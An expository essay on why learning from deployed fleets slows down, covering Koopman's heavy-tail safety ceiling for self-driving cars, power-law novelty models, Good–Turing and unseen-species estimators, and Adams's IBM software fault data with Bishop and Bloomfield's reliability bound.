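# Rare events and diminishing returns from deployment experience

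## The argument that learning from deployment slows down

Many machines now improve through use. A company puts cars, robots or software into service, records what happens, picks out the failures, and repairs or retrains the system before redeploying it. Engineers call this learning from a deployed fleet. It is attractive because what one car encounters can change how every car drives a few weeks later. According to a well-known argument from the safety engineering of self-driving cars, this learning slows down because the fleet soon learns to handle everyday situations, and those that remain are so rare that further driving seldom encounters them.

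Take a car that has to learn about stop signs. The argument has four steps.

1. The car learns common situations first. A fleet passes red octagons on posts thousands of times a day, so any fault in handling them shows up at once and engineers correct it early.
2. The failures that remain lie in rare situations. A road worker around a bend holds a stop sign on a pole and is about to flip it to "slow". A student at the corner wears a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it.
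3. Rare situations arrive slowly. If the T-shirt turns up once in 100 million miles, the fleet must drive about that far, on average, to meet it once.
4. So each further mile teaches less. Nearly all of the new miles repeat the ordinary octagon, and when something new does appear, learning it prevents only a failure that would seldom have happened again.

The examples of the worker's sign and the T-shirt come from *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay by Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. An edge case is a situation that is missing or under-represented in the data a system has learned from, so the system is likely to handle it badly. The sign and the T-shirt are edge cases if the training data lack them, regardless of how odd they look to a person. A high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car whose developers kept it away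 from construction zones during training. Koopman has also seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, which would presumably not be edge cases for a car trained only there.

A situation can be rare without being difficult. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, distinguish edge cases from corner cases, which are combinations of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian all at once. Even a rare combination is not an edge case if the car can handle it without special design work.

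The other term is the long tail, or heavy tail. When situations on the road are ranked from most to least common, the distribution has a long tail if very many situations are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what happens. It has a light tail if the rare ones together account for very little. The four steps hold in both cases, but slow learning is a safety problem only if the tail is heavy. With a light tail, the slowdown is harmless because the fleet has little left to find.

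### Koopman's ceiling

Koopman gave the argument its usual form in a June 2018 position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. Its abstract, which Koopman posted online as *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, criticizes a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process", in which developers drive a vehicle until something goes wrong, fix the problem, and resume driving. If real-world surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, that cycle might never reach acceptable safety.

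Koopman (2018) sets out the arithmetic in the October slides *Software Risk and Autonomy*. To show by driving alone that critical mishaps occur no more than once per 100 million miles, a developer needs to test for three to ten times that distance or more. Koopman settles on a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If the car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, there could be 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, or 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In the first case, the car would meet each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. In the second, it would meet only 1% of the kinds over the same distance, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

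The table extends the two cases to other distances. It assumes that surprises arrive independently and that engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears.

| Miles driven | Kinds met, of 100 | Miles between remaining surprises | Kinds met, of 100,000 | Miles between remaining surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 63 | 2.7 million | 100 | 1.001 million |
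| 1 billion | 100 | practically none remain | 995 | 1.01 million |
| 10 billion | 100 | practically none remain | about 9,500 | 1.1 million |
| 100 billion | 100 | practically none remain | about 63,000 | 2.7 million |

The 100,000-kind case conflicts with the usual way of putting the argument, because the fleet meets a new surprise about once per million miles at the start and at nearly the same rate a billion miles later. Each fix removes only a tiny amount of risk throughout. "Learning slows down" can therefore refer to three quantities that need not change together: the new cases a fleet finds per mile, the new cases it finds per doubling of its total experience, and the risk that remains. Real roads mix common surprises with rare ones, so early fixes remove a lot of risk and later fixes remove little, which is the pattern in step four.

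"Ceiling" is also a little strong for this example, because with 100,000 kinds of surprise the risk eventually falls, halving after about 69 billion miles. In practice, the reduction is limited by how far anyone can feasibly drive.

Koopman's case is conditional too. He writes in the abstract that heavy-tailed surprises "could" defeat the cycle, and the slide on the real world's distribution has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". The usual reason for expecting a heavy tail is that situations combine. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the long-tail problem to the rarity of safety-critical events in an environment where many things can vary at once. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *What's Hard About Long Tails*, estimates that if a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact in novel ways, problems can arise in 100^6, or a trillion, distinct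 places. (This counts the same six subsystems many times over, but the number of different groups of six is still about 1.2 billion, far too many to fix one by one.) A commenter there objects, rightly it seems, that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. Someone would have to measure whether the student's T-shirt and everything like it account for a hundredth of the danger at stop signs or half of it, because counting combinations cannot show this.

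The arithmetic also rests on optimistic assumptions about the fleet. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that surprises often occur together. On Halloween, for example, every car encounters unfamiliar-looking pedestrians on the same evening, before anyone can issue a fix.

### Why forecasters disagree about it

Koopman was writing about cars, but the argument also matters for some forecasts of rapid AI progress, in which robots improve through the work they do. How fast they would improve depends on how much they learn from each additional hour of work.

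Optimism about accumulated experience often draws on Wright's law, the observation that a quantity such as unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative experience. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, described the pattern in aircraft manufacture in 1936. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet's errors at stop signs followed such a law and fell by 20% per doubling. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in miles, about 11% of the original error rate would remain. Returns per mile diminish even under this law, since the tenth doubling takes 512 times as many miles as the first for the same 20% reduction. However, if the fleet's total mileage doubles every six months, ten doublings take five years and progress looks steady over time. If the fleet stays the same size, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

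So both sides can accept that cars learn less from each additional mile. They can still disagree about how long experience will keep doubling, and about whether the percentage improvement per doubling measured in common situations also holds in rare ones. Wright's law originally described costs, and a car can become much cheaper to build without getting better at reading a hand-held sign.

*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, discusses the possibility of rapid growth through an "industrial explosion". In the first phase, AI directs human labour, and in the second, autonomous machinery replicates itself. The paper considers the case for a physical economy that doubles every week, and holds that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. *How fast could robot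 production scale up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that this number was doubling every six months. It adds that capable humanoids could in time generate the training data needed to improve further, but only after a large number of capable robots had been deployed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect real-world conditions to determine how fast AI improves. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved in a loop in which better technology produced better data, which in turn improved the technology. This took a few hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for the cars. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan generalises the point, saying that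 learning from the internet is over and AI now "needs to learn by doing".

Narayanan and Kapoor's stated reasons differ from Koopman's, though people often conflate the two views. They say the loop was slow because safety considerations limited how much larger each round could be than the last, and they do not appeal to heavy tails. If caution is the only thing that slows learning, a robot that can fail harmlessly, say by dropping a box in an empty warehouse, should learn quickly, whereas heavy tails would slow that robot's learning too.

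In driving, the rarity of dangerous events and the need for caution together slow learning. American drivers cover roughly three trillion miles a year, so a fleet that did all of their driving would take just over a week to cover the 69 billion miles needed to halve the risk in Koopman's case with 100,000 kinds of surprise. In that time it would also meet about 50,000 unsafe surprises, far faster than engineers could fix them. A large enough fleet could in theory overcome the rarity of these events, but only by accepting the failures that caution is meant to prevent.

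Their later writing keeps the framework but acknowledges its limits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many limits on AI systems lie outside those systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference keynote, accepts that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, could overturn the framework. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects capabilities to keep improving quickly while the slow pace of human and organisational change holds back the effects.

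Some forecasts depend little on deployment experience. In the scenario *AI 2027*, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes it, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. Koopman's arithmetic does not directly apply to such a forecast, and would matter only if the system still had to encounter a hand-held stop sign before it could handle one.

### Three replies, and what would settle the matter

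People who think the slowdown can be avoided give three main replies. The first is targeted collection, in which developers search for rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur in ordinary driving, because most driving data is uneventful, as the driver-assistance company Mobileye notes in *Driving the Long Tail*. The second is simulation, which can stage the worker and the T-shirt a million times overnight, although Koopman objects in his slides that it "only tests things you have thought of". The third is generalization, or behaving correctly in situations that were not in the training data. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in 2026 that a new 16-year-old driver can reason through situations never seen before.

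Generalization is the most direct challenge to the argument, because Koopman's numbers depend on the assumption that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose engineers retrain the car on hand-held signs and it then also handles the T-shirt, the sticker on a backpack and the sign lying in the bed of a truck. Those four cases should then count as one kind of surprise, and the 100,000 kinds may shrink to a number that a fleet can cover. Engineers can test this by fixing one failure and then measuring the car on related cases they kept out of training. Wide improvement on those cases would count heavily against the argument, while no improvement would count for it.

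A developer could use fleet records to study the shape of the tail by logging every failure whose cause had never appeared before and tracking how the rate of such failures changes with mileage. A rate that fell close to zero while the fleet kept driving would suggest a light tail, while a low but steady rate would suggest a heavy one, provided the new failures were dangerous and not merely new. The comparison has to stay within the same territory because a change of place or season can leave a different set of edge cases unresolved, as Koopman, Kane and Black note. A fleet that keeps entering new cities may keep encountering new kinds of failure even if each city's tail is light.

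Part of the tail may also be more regular than the argument suggests. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a formula with one or two parameters predicts the tail of risky driving behavior very well, even though the available data come overwhelmingly from normal driving. If that holds up, developers could estimate how often dangerous behavior will occur without waiting to see it, though they would still have to teach the car what to do.

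The argument also depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable. In the comments on *What's Hard About Long Tails*, one participant argues that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and that in some fields testing and fixing can reach that threshold even if the tail never ends. Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than humans. If they are right, the cars have passed at least the threshold of human-level safety despite a heavy tail, and the continued discovery of new edge cases would not show otherwise. A failure rate that stops falling while still above the level people will accept, even as miles and fixes accumulate, would support Koopman's ceiling.

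A car can also try to avoid the problem by detecting that it faces a surprise and falling back on something safe, as Koopman's 2018 abstract recommends. Evidence on this approach has to include the problems that caution causes. A car that stopped for every T-shirt with an octagon on it would have a clean record at stop signs but would be a hazard to the traffic behind it. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a vehicle that immobilizes itself in a situation it cannot handle may block emergency responders.

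## How the chance of meeting something new falls with experience

The four-step argument implies that learning slows down, but not how fast. A simple model gives a rate by treating driving as a long series of encounters, each with one situation from a fixed list. At every encounter, situation k comes up with probability p_k, regardless of what came before. The car mishandles each situation the first time and handles it correctly from then on. The ordinary octagon might have a probability of one in 10, the road worker's hand-held sign one in 10,000, and the T-shirt one in 100 million.

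The chance that a fleet has still not met situation k after n encounters is (1 − p_k)^n. For the next encounter to be the fleet's first with that situation, the fleet must miss it n times and then meet it, which has probability p_k(1 − p_k)^n. Adding this up over the whole list gives the novelty rate, the chance that the next situation is of a kind never met before:

novelty rate after n encounters = Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^n

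Common situations soon add almost nothing to the sum, because the fleet has almost certainly met them already. A situation far rarer than one in n still contributes, but very little by itself. Situations with a probability of about 1/n each contribute the most, so the new situations the fleet meets tend to be rarer ones as it gains experience.

In this model the car fails exactly when it meets something new, so the novelty rate measures both the new cases found per encounter and the remaining risk. On real roads these two can differ because some mistakes do more harm than others. A car that brakes for the T-shirt wastes a few seconds, while one that ignores the road worker's sign may drive into oncoming traffic.

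Hutter (2021) and Novikov (2026) reached the same sum from different starting points. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter sought the simplest explanation of scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's error and the data, model size or computing power used to train it. He analysed a program that stores every labelled example and can answer only when an example recurs. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov started from a general model of how people, organisations and machines gain experience. His "learning level" is the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation, which is one minus the novelty rate if the learner never forgets.

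Both authors work out the case where the tail follows a power law, with p_k proportional to k^(−a). A rough version of the derivation takes three steps.

1. After n encounters, the fleet has probably met every situation more likely than about 1/n and missed most of the others.
2. Setting k^(−a) equal to 1/n puts the boundary at about k = n^(1/a). The number of kinds met therefore grows as n^(1/a).
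3. The situations beyond the boundary have a total probability proportional to the boundary raised to the power 1 − a, which works out as n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

So the novelty rate falls as n^(−α), where the learning exponent is α = 1 − 1/a. (Hutter and Novikov write the tail exponent as one plus another letter, but their formulas are equivalent.) When a is closer to 1, the tail is heavier and α is smaller.

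Hutter tested the formula's reasoning on the opening of a book, treating each distinct word as a situation. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the curve later fell faster because the text had a finite vocabulary and the program was running out of new words. He also examined how noisy these curves are, which matters because a fleet has only one history. Each encounter is either new or not, so the novelty rate at a given moment can't be estimated from one run. The average rate since the start is much steadier, and its relative noise shrinks as n^(−1/(2a)).

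### Four environments compared

The table shows the model's results for four lists of situations. In the geometric case, each situation is half as likely as the one before it. The last column assumes the fleet starts with no experience and has had a million encounters.

| Environment | New kinds found in each doubling of experience | Change in novelty rate per doubling | Experience needed to cut novelty tenfold | Encounters that are still new after a million |
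|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely situations | rise at first, then die out | falls faster and faster | 2,300 more encounters | practically none |
| Geometric tail | about 1 every time | halves | 10 times as much | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 1.41 times as many as in the doubling before | falls 29% | 100 times as much | 1 in 1,400 |
| Power law, a = 1.25 | 1.74 times as many as in the doubling before | falls 13% | 100,000 times as much | 1 in 15 |

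When all K situations are equally likely, the novelty rate after n encounters is (1 − 1/K)^n, or roughly e^(−n/K). It falls exponentially, dropping tenfold with every additional 2.3K encounters. With 1,000 situations, the fleet finds 250 new kinds as it goes from 693 to 1,386 encounters, more than in any other doubling. Three doublings later, going from 5,544 to 11,088 encounters, it finds only about four.

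In the power-law rows, each doubling of experience turns up more new kinds of situation than the doubling before it, contrary to a common version of the argument, in which each doubling turns up fewer. With a = 2, a fleet meets about 1,400 kinds in its first million encounters, about 570 more in the second million, and about 800 more in the next two million, which complete the next doubling. With a = 1.25, it meets about 86,000 kinds in the first million and about 63,000 more in the second, and the number of new kinds per doubling keeps rising after that.

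Whatever the value of a, the new kinds found in one doubling are on average half as common as those found in the doubling before, so finding each one removes half as much risk. With a = 2, the fleet finds 1.41 times as many new kinds as in the previous doubling but removes only 0.71 times as much risk. An engineer who counted only the entries in the fault log would see the number of discoveries rise and miss the fall in the risk each one removes.

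The number of new cases that each doubling of experience brings depends on whether the probabilities of rare cases fall faster or slower than geometrically. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the equivalent problem of throwing balls at an endless row of boxes and counting how many boxes contain a ball. If each box is half as likely as the one before, every doubling of the number of balls fills one new box on average. If the probabilities fall more slowly, so that neighbouring boxes far down the row are almost equally likely, the number of new boxes per doubling grows without limit, as it does for all power laws. The number of new cases per doubling permanently declines only if the list of possible cases is finite or its probabilities fall faster than geometrically.

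New cases per encounter, by contrast, decline in every environment. In this sense, there is always less to learn from each further mile.

Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise belongs in the table's first row, although he used it to illustrate a heavy tail. Because all the kinds are equally likely, risk in the model falls exponentially, dropping tenfold every 230 billion miles. His billion miles of testing cover only the start of that curve. Over any distance a developer can afford to drive, a long but finite list of rare situations may be harder to learn than situations whose frequencies follow a power law.

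### Heavy tails and Wright's law

A quantity that falls as n^(−α) drops by the same percentage with every doubling of n, so in the model a heavy tail produces a Wright's-law curve. The illustration in which errors at stop signs fell by 20% per doubling corresponds to α = 0.32, which a tail with a = 1.47 would produce. If situations are equally likely, errors depart from Wright's law by eventually falling faster than any constant percentage per doubling.

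An optimist who expects steady improvement with each doubling of experience and a sceptic who points to the heavy tail may therefore be assuming the same type of curve with different values of α.

If a fleet's total experience doubles every six months, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of meeting something new falls tenfold in 20 months with the geometric tail, 3.3 years with a = 2, and 8.3 years with a = 1.25. Each further tenfold fall takes just as long.

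A fleet of constant size with one year of experience must reach 10, 100 or 100,000 years for the same three tenfold cuts.

Two things limit how long a growing fleet can keep up the pace. The first is the total amount of driving in the world. A fleet that starts with 100 million miles passes three trillion, about what all American drivers cover in a year, after 15 doublings. With a = 1.25, it needs nearly 17 doublings to cut the chance of meeting something new tenfold.

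Engineering effort is the other limit, because the model assumes that someone fixes every new case immediately. If experience doubles every six months, the number of new cases per year stays constant under a geometric tail, but doubles annually with a = 2 and triples annually with a = 1.25. The staff or computing power needed for repairs has to grow at the same pace unless each repair comes to require less of it or covers many cases.

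A Wright's-law curve does not prove that the tail is heavy. Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment, but he also shows that other mechanisms produce the same shape. For example, the average of many learners or skills can follow a power law if each improves exponentially but at widely different speeds. Something similar can happen in neural network training when different components of the error shrink at different speeds.

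His model also yields a power law when all situations are equally likely, provided new situations become harder to master as fewer remain. A fleet's error curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so any estimate of the tail exponent from falling failure rates is less reliable.

### What can cause a plateau

For any fixed list of situations, the novelty rate in the model eventually falls towards zero. Novikov proves a related result, that the learning level cannot go down if the learner never forgets and the world stays the same. A heavy tail alone can therefore make progress extremely slow, but it cannot permanently stop or reverse it.

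If situations come in clusters of similar rarity, a fleet may meet nearly everything in one cluster long before it starts meeting the next, so it can go for long periods with few new situations. Gnedin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the number of new kinds per doubling of experience swings between almost none and ever larger numbers. In such an environment, a year with few surprises would be weak evidence about the years after it.

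A permanent plateau needs another cause, and Novikov works out one, forgetting, in detail. Let w be the probability that the learner masters an unmastered situation when it meets one, and u the probability that it forgets a mastered situation when it meets one. Gains and losses balance when w times the unmastered share equals u times the mastered share, so in the long run the learning level approaches w/(w + u). If w is 90% and u is 1%, the ceiling is 98.9%, and the car mishandles about 1.1% of encounters however far the fleet drives.

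In this formula, a situation can be forgotten only when it occurs, so common and rare situations have the same upper limit. Neural networks often forget differently, because training on new examples can erase what they learned from old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

Novikov's general model allows for losses of this kind, and a small change to the calculation shows their effect. Suppose every encounter of any kind has a one-in-a-million chance of erasing a given mastered situation, and the car always masters what it meets. In the long run, it would be able to handle the road worker's sign, which appears in one in 10,000 encounters, about 99% of the time. It would be able to handle the T-shirt, which appears in one in 100 million, about 1% of the time. Forgetting would therefore affect the rarest situations most, though developers can counter this by keeping old examples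 in the training set.

Failed fixes have a milder effect if engineers can try again. When each attempt succeeds half the time and nothing learned is lost, the curve keeps its shape, but the fleet needs twice as much experience to reach any point on it. The curve has a floor only if no fix works for some situations, for instance because the car's sensors cannot detect the danger.

New vehicles, road layouts and fashions can also keep the novelty rate up by creating situations the fleet hasn't met. The rate stops falling once these situations appear as fast as the fleet learns the old ones. When a real fleet's failure rate levels off, engineers therefore have several explanations to check before attributing it to the long tail of rare situations.

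### Estimating novelty from a fleet's records

All of this assumes known probabilities, which no developer has. But a developer can still estimate the novelty rate by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

The share of logged encounters whose kind appears only once in the log estimates the chance that the next encounter will be new. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) mention one way to see why in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. Each encounter in the log can be treated as the next one for a fleet that has logged only the others, and it would be new to that fleet only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log.

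Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 takeovers by safety drivers, and engineers have sorted them by cause. The counts below are invented.

| Times a cause has appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | more than 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of causes | 200 | 50 | 25 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 90 |

The engineers have found 400 causes, and 200 of them have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is 200 divided by the 10,000 takeovers so far, so there is about a 2% chance that the next takeover will have a cause nobody has recorded before.

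The same counts provide evidence about the tail, which the error curve could not. Gnedin and colleagues show that under a power law, the share of known kinds that have appeared exactly once settles at 1/a. Conversely, if that share settles at a constant between 0 and 1 as experience grows, the tail at least approximately follows a power law. Here the share is one half, which suggests a = 2. With a finite list or a geometric tail, it would fall towards zero. A developer would need to track the share over several doublings of experience, because almost any environment could produce a single reading of one half at an early stage.

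Mossel and Ohannessian judge the Good–Turing estimate by its relative error, the percentage by which it misses the true novelty rate. Unexpectedly, the estimate is reliable by that standard for heavy tails but fails for geometric ones. In a geometric tail where each situation is half as likely as the last, only about 1.4 kinds on average will have appeared exactly once, whether the fleet has had a million encounters or a billion. The actual count varies between zero, one, two and three, so the estimate is often off by a large percentage.

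They prove that no method can succeed for every distribution. Their proof constructs pairs of light-tailed distributions that can produce identical records, even though the true novelty rate in one is 1.4 times that in the other. The novelty rate under a geometric tail is tiny in absolute terms, so this failure is less alarming for safety than it sounds.

### Forecasting the next doubling

Good and G. H. Toulmin extended the method in 1956 to predict how many new kinds a further period of observation will reveal. For a period as long as the first, the forecast is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. In the invented log this gives 200 − 50 + 25 − 16 + 11 − 8 = 162, assuming that the 90 more common causes split evenly between odd and even counts and so cancel out. The forecast is below 200 because the novelty rate falls as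 the fleet collects the second 10,000 takeovers.

The alternating signs come from a series expansion. If the fleet is expected to encounter a kind λ times in the first period, the chance of missing it then and meeting it in a second period t times as long is about e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the bracket gives tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 and so on. Multiplied by e^(−λ), these terms become t times the chance of seeing the kind once, minus t² times the chance of seeing it twice, plus t³ times the chance of seeing it three times, and so on. Adding over all kinds and replacing the summed chances with the observed counts gives the forecast.

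*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts the example that started this line of work. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s and caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher's answer was the forerunner of the Good–Toulmin formula, which estimates 75 new species.

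The formula works well when the second period is no longer than the first, but it becomes unreliable beyond that because t^i grows exponentially with i once t exceeds 1. For a second period twice as long as the first, the terms for the six smallest counts in the invented log add up to −16 new causes. A single cause that had appeared 100 times would shift the forecast by 2^100, a number with 31 digits. Orlitsky and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of the higher counts, which extends the formula to values of t proportional to the logarithm of n.

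They also prove that no method can reach further for every distribution. Because the reach grows with the logarithm of the number of recorded encounters, raising that number from a million to a billion extends it by only 50%.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) adds margins of error. For a forecast of one doubling, the variance is roughly the number of kinds already seen plus the number forecast. In the invented log, the variance is 400 + 162 = 562. The standard deviation is therefore about 24, and a 95% interval runs from about 116 to 208 new causes.

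Beyond one doubling, the choice of method matters a great deal. In one of Eriksson's tests, a program drew 1,000 words at random from *Hamlet* and predicted how many new ones the next 5,000 would contain. The 95% intervals based on the older smoothed method contained the true number about 15% of the time, while those from Eriksson's new estimator contained it about 95% of the time.

Forecasting further ahead requires assuming a power-law tail. Eriksson recommends a simple formula that needs only the number of kinds seen, S, and the share of them seen once, s. For a further period r times as long as the first, it predicts S × ((1 + r)^s − 1) new kinds. For the invented log, it gives 166 new kinds when the further period is as long as the first, close to the Good–Toulmin figure, and 865 when it is nine times as long. The second figure depends on the same power law continuing into the unseen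 part of the tail. In Eriksson's comparisons on real data, the power-law formulas were not consistently better than the others, even at long range.

A more basic danger is that these methods assume encounters would look much the same if shuffled, when in fact their order matters. Eriksson tested several methods on messages from an online social network. They gave very different results on the original sequence and on shuffled copies, and success on the shuffled copies did not carry over to the original.

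A fleet that starts operating in a new city or drives through its first winter breaks the assumption in the same way. Events that come in bunches, such as Halloween costumes, also cause problems. Eriksson's version of the problem allows for some bunching by treating everything recorded in a day as one observation, but how to calculate reliable margins of error for strongly bunched data is still an open problem. A developer can still test the method on the fleet's own log by forecasting the second half from the first and comparing the forecast with a count of what appeared.

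### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is generalization. Like Koopman's arithmetic, it assumes that each lesson covers only one kind of situation. Novikov says that his yes-or-no variables cannot represent generalization or the transfer of skills. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, although he thinks it captures a true reason for the observed scaling laws.

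As a partial fix, Hutter also considers grouping similar situations and counting each group as one item. The mathematics then carries over, provided the groups stay fixed, but he thinks it more plausible that they would change as data accumulate. A car that has seen three signs may treat a sticker of a stop sign as something new, but after seeing 3,000 it may recognise the sticker as another picture of a sign. If so, experience changes the list of situations as well as the share of it that the fleet has covered.

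In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied networks that must work out hidden structure instead of memorising a list. They generated artificial sequences by expanding a category label through several layers of rules, much as a grammar expands a sentence into phrases and words. In one layer, the rules' probabilities followed a power law.

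Networks trained to recover the label eventually improved with the simple model's exponent, 1 − 1/a, but only after a long initial stretch that grew many times longer with each added layer. When the task was to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the earlier ones, the layered structure set the exponent, and the tail affected only the finer details of the curve. Knowing a exactly would therefore not be enough for an engineer to calculate how fast the errors of such a learner would fall.

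## Software bugs that appear once in thousands of years of use

Engineers have counted rare failures more exactly in software than on roads. A program given the same input in the same state fails in the same way, so engineers can usually trace a failure to a mistake in the code, called a fault, and recognise that fault when it causes another failure. A popular product also runs on thousands of computers at once, which together build up thousands of years of use.

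### Adams's count at IBM

In 1984 Ed Adams published a study of nine of IBM's most widely used software products, including the operating system MVS. He examined every failure report over several years and traced each one to its origin. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his data, sorting the faults by how often each would cause a failure for a single user. The table gives the averages for the nine products.

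| Average time between failures from one such fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each cause a given user a failure about once in 5,000 years. The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The rarest class makes up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults in each product. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) point out in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* that a developer could remove more than 60% of the errors and cut the failure rate by less than 3%.

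These figures include many rare faults, but together those faults cause few of the failures, so the tail is not heavy in the sense that matters for risk. Adams could only count faults that someone had already run into, so there must be more rare faults than Adams counted. But faults three times rarer than the 5,000-year faults would have to be three times as numerous to add another 0.8% of failures.

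Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. He found that most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of high-rate faults, which turn up early in a product's life. Once a product had seen some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to wait until a fault caused trouble before fixing it, because fixes can introduce new mistakes. A customer who runs a product for ten years has about a 0.2% chance of encountering any given 5,000-year fault. If one fix in 100 broke something this customer relied on, installing the fix for such a fault in advance would do more harm than good.

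That reasoning assumes that all failures are about equally harmful. A fault that would crash a payroll program once in 5,000 years is a nuisance, but one that would release radiation from a medical device might be worth fixing at almost any price.

Cobb and Mills calculate that testing software by imitating real use lengthens the time between failures about 21 times as effectively as trying to exercise every path through the code, because imitating use tends to find the frequent faults first, while exercising every path is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. This strongly supports learning from ordinary operation, but mainly at the beginning. After engineers have removed the frequent faults, those that remain differ much less in frequency, and finding the next one by imitating use takes centuries of running time.

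### A limit on the failure rate that holds for any tail

Adams needed years of records to estimate how often each fault caused failures. In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) found an upper limit on the failure rate that can be calculated from just the number of faults, N, and the time the program has been in use, t. Their later paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), sets out the derivation, which assumes that engineers fix each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure.

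1. A fault that causes λ failures per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of staying hidden for t hours.
2. It can cause future failures only if it has stayed hidden, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is λe^(−λt).
3. This contribution is small for a frequent fault, which engineers have almost certainly fixed, and also for a very rare one, which seldom causes a failure. Setting the derivative (1 − λt)e^(−λt) to zero puts the maximum at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e·t).
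4. No fault can contribute more than that, so N faults together contribute at most N/(e·t).

For a program with 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures an hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. The limit applies to the expected rate, so a program can exceed it by chance. A single fault with λ = 1/t has a 37% chance of remaining after t hours, and if it remains, it causes failures at a rate of 1/t.

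The next table applies the calculation to an imaginary product with 1,000 faults in the proportions Adams found. Years of use are totaled across all customers, so 1,000 customers accumulate 10,000 years in a decade.

| Total use | Faults found | Failures per year of use | Bishop and Bloomfield's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.4 | none |
| 10 years | 46 | 3.2 | 37 |
| 100 years | 191 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
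| 1,000 years | 551 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 years | 954 | 0.009 | 0.037 |

Each tenfold increase in use uncovers more faults than the one before (145, then 360, then 403), yet the failure rate keeps falling. The power-law model also predicted that discoveries would rise while risk fell. The last row is probably too favourable, because the table of faults omits those that occur less than once in 5,000 years.

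For any finite list of situations, the limit halves whenever total use doubles, whatever the shape of the tail. The model can still predict much slower learning for heavy tails because a power law has an endless list of situations, so N is infinite and there is no limit. A long finite list does have a limit, but it may be too loose to be useful for a very long time. For Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise, the limit after a billion miles is one surprise per 27,000 miles, although the car in his example already averages about a million miles between surprises. At 100 billion miles, both figures are 2.7 million miles between surprises, because every kind of surprise then has exactly the worst possible frequency.

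Engineers sometimes require critical systems to fail less than once per billion hours. According to the formula, a program with a single fault could need up to 368 million hours of use, or about 42,000 years, before it is guaranteed to meet that standard.

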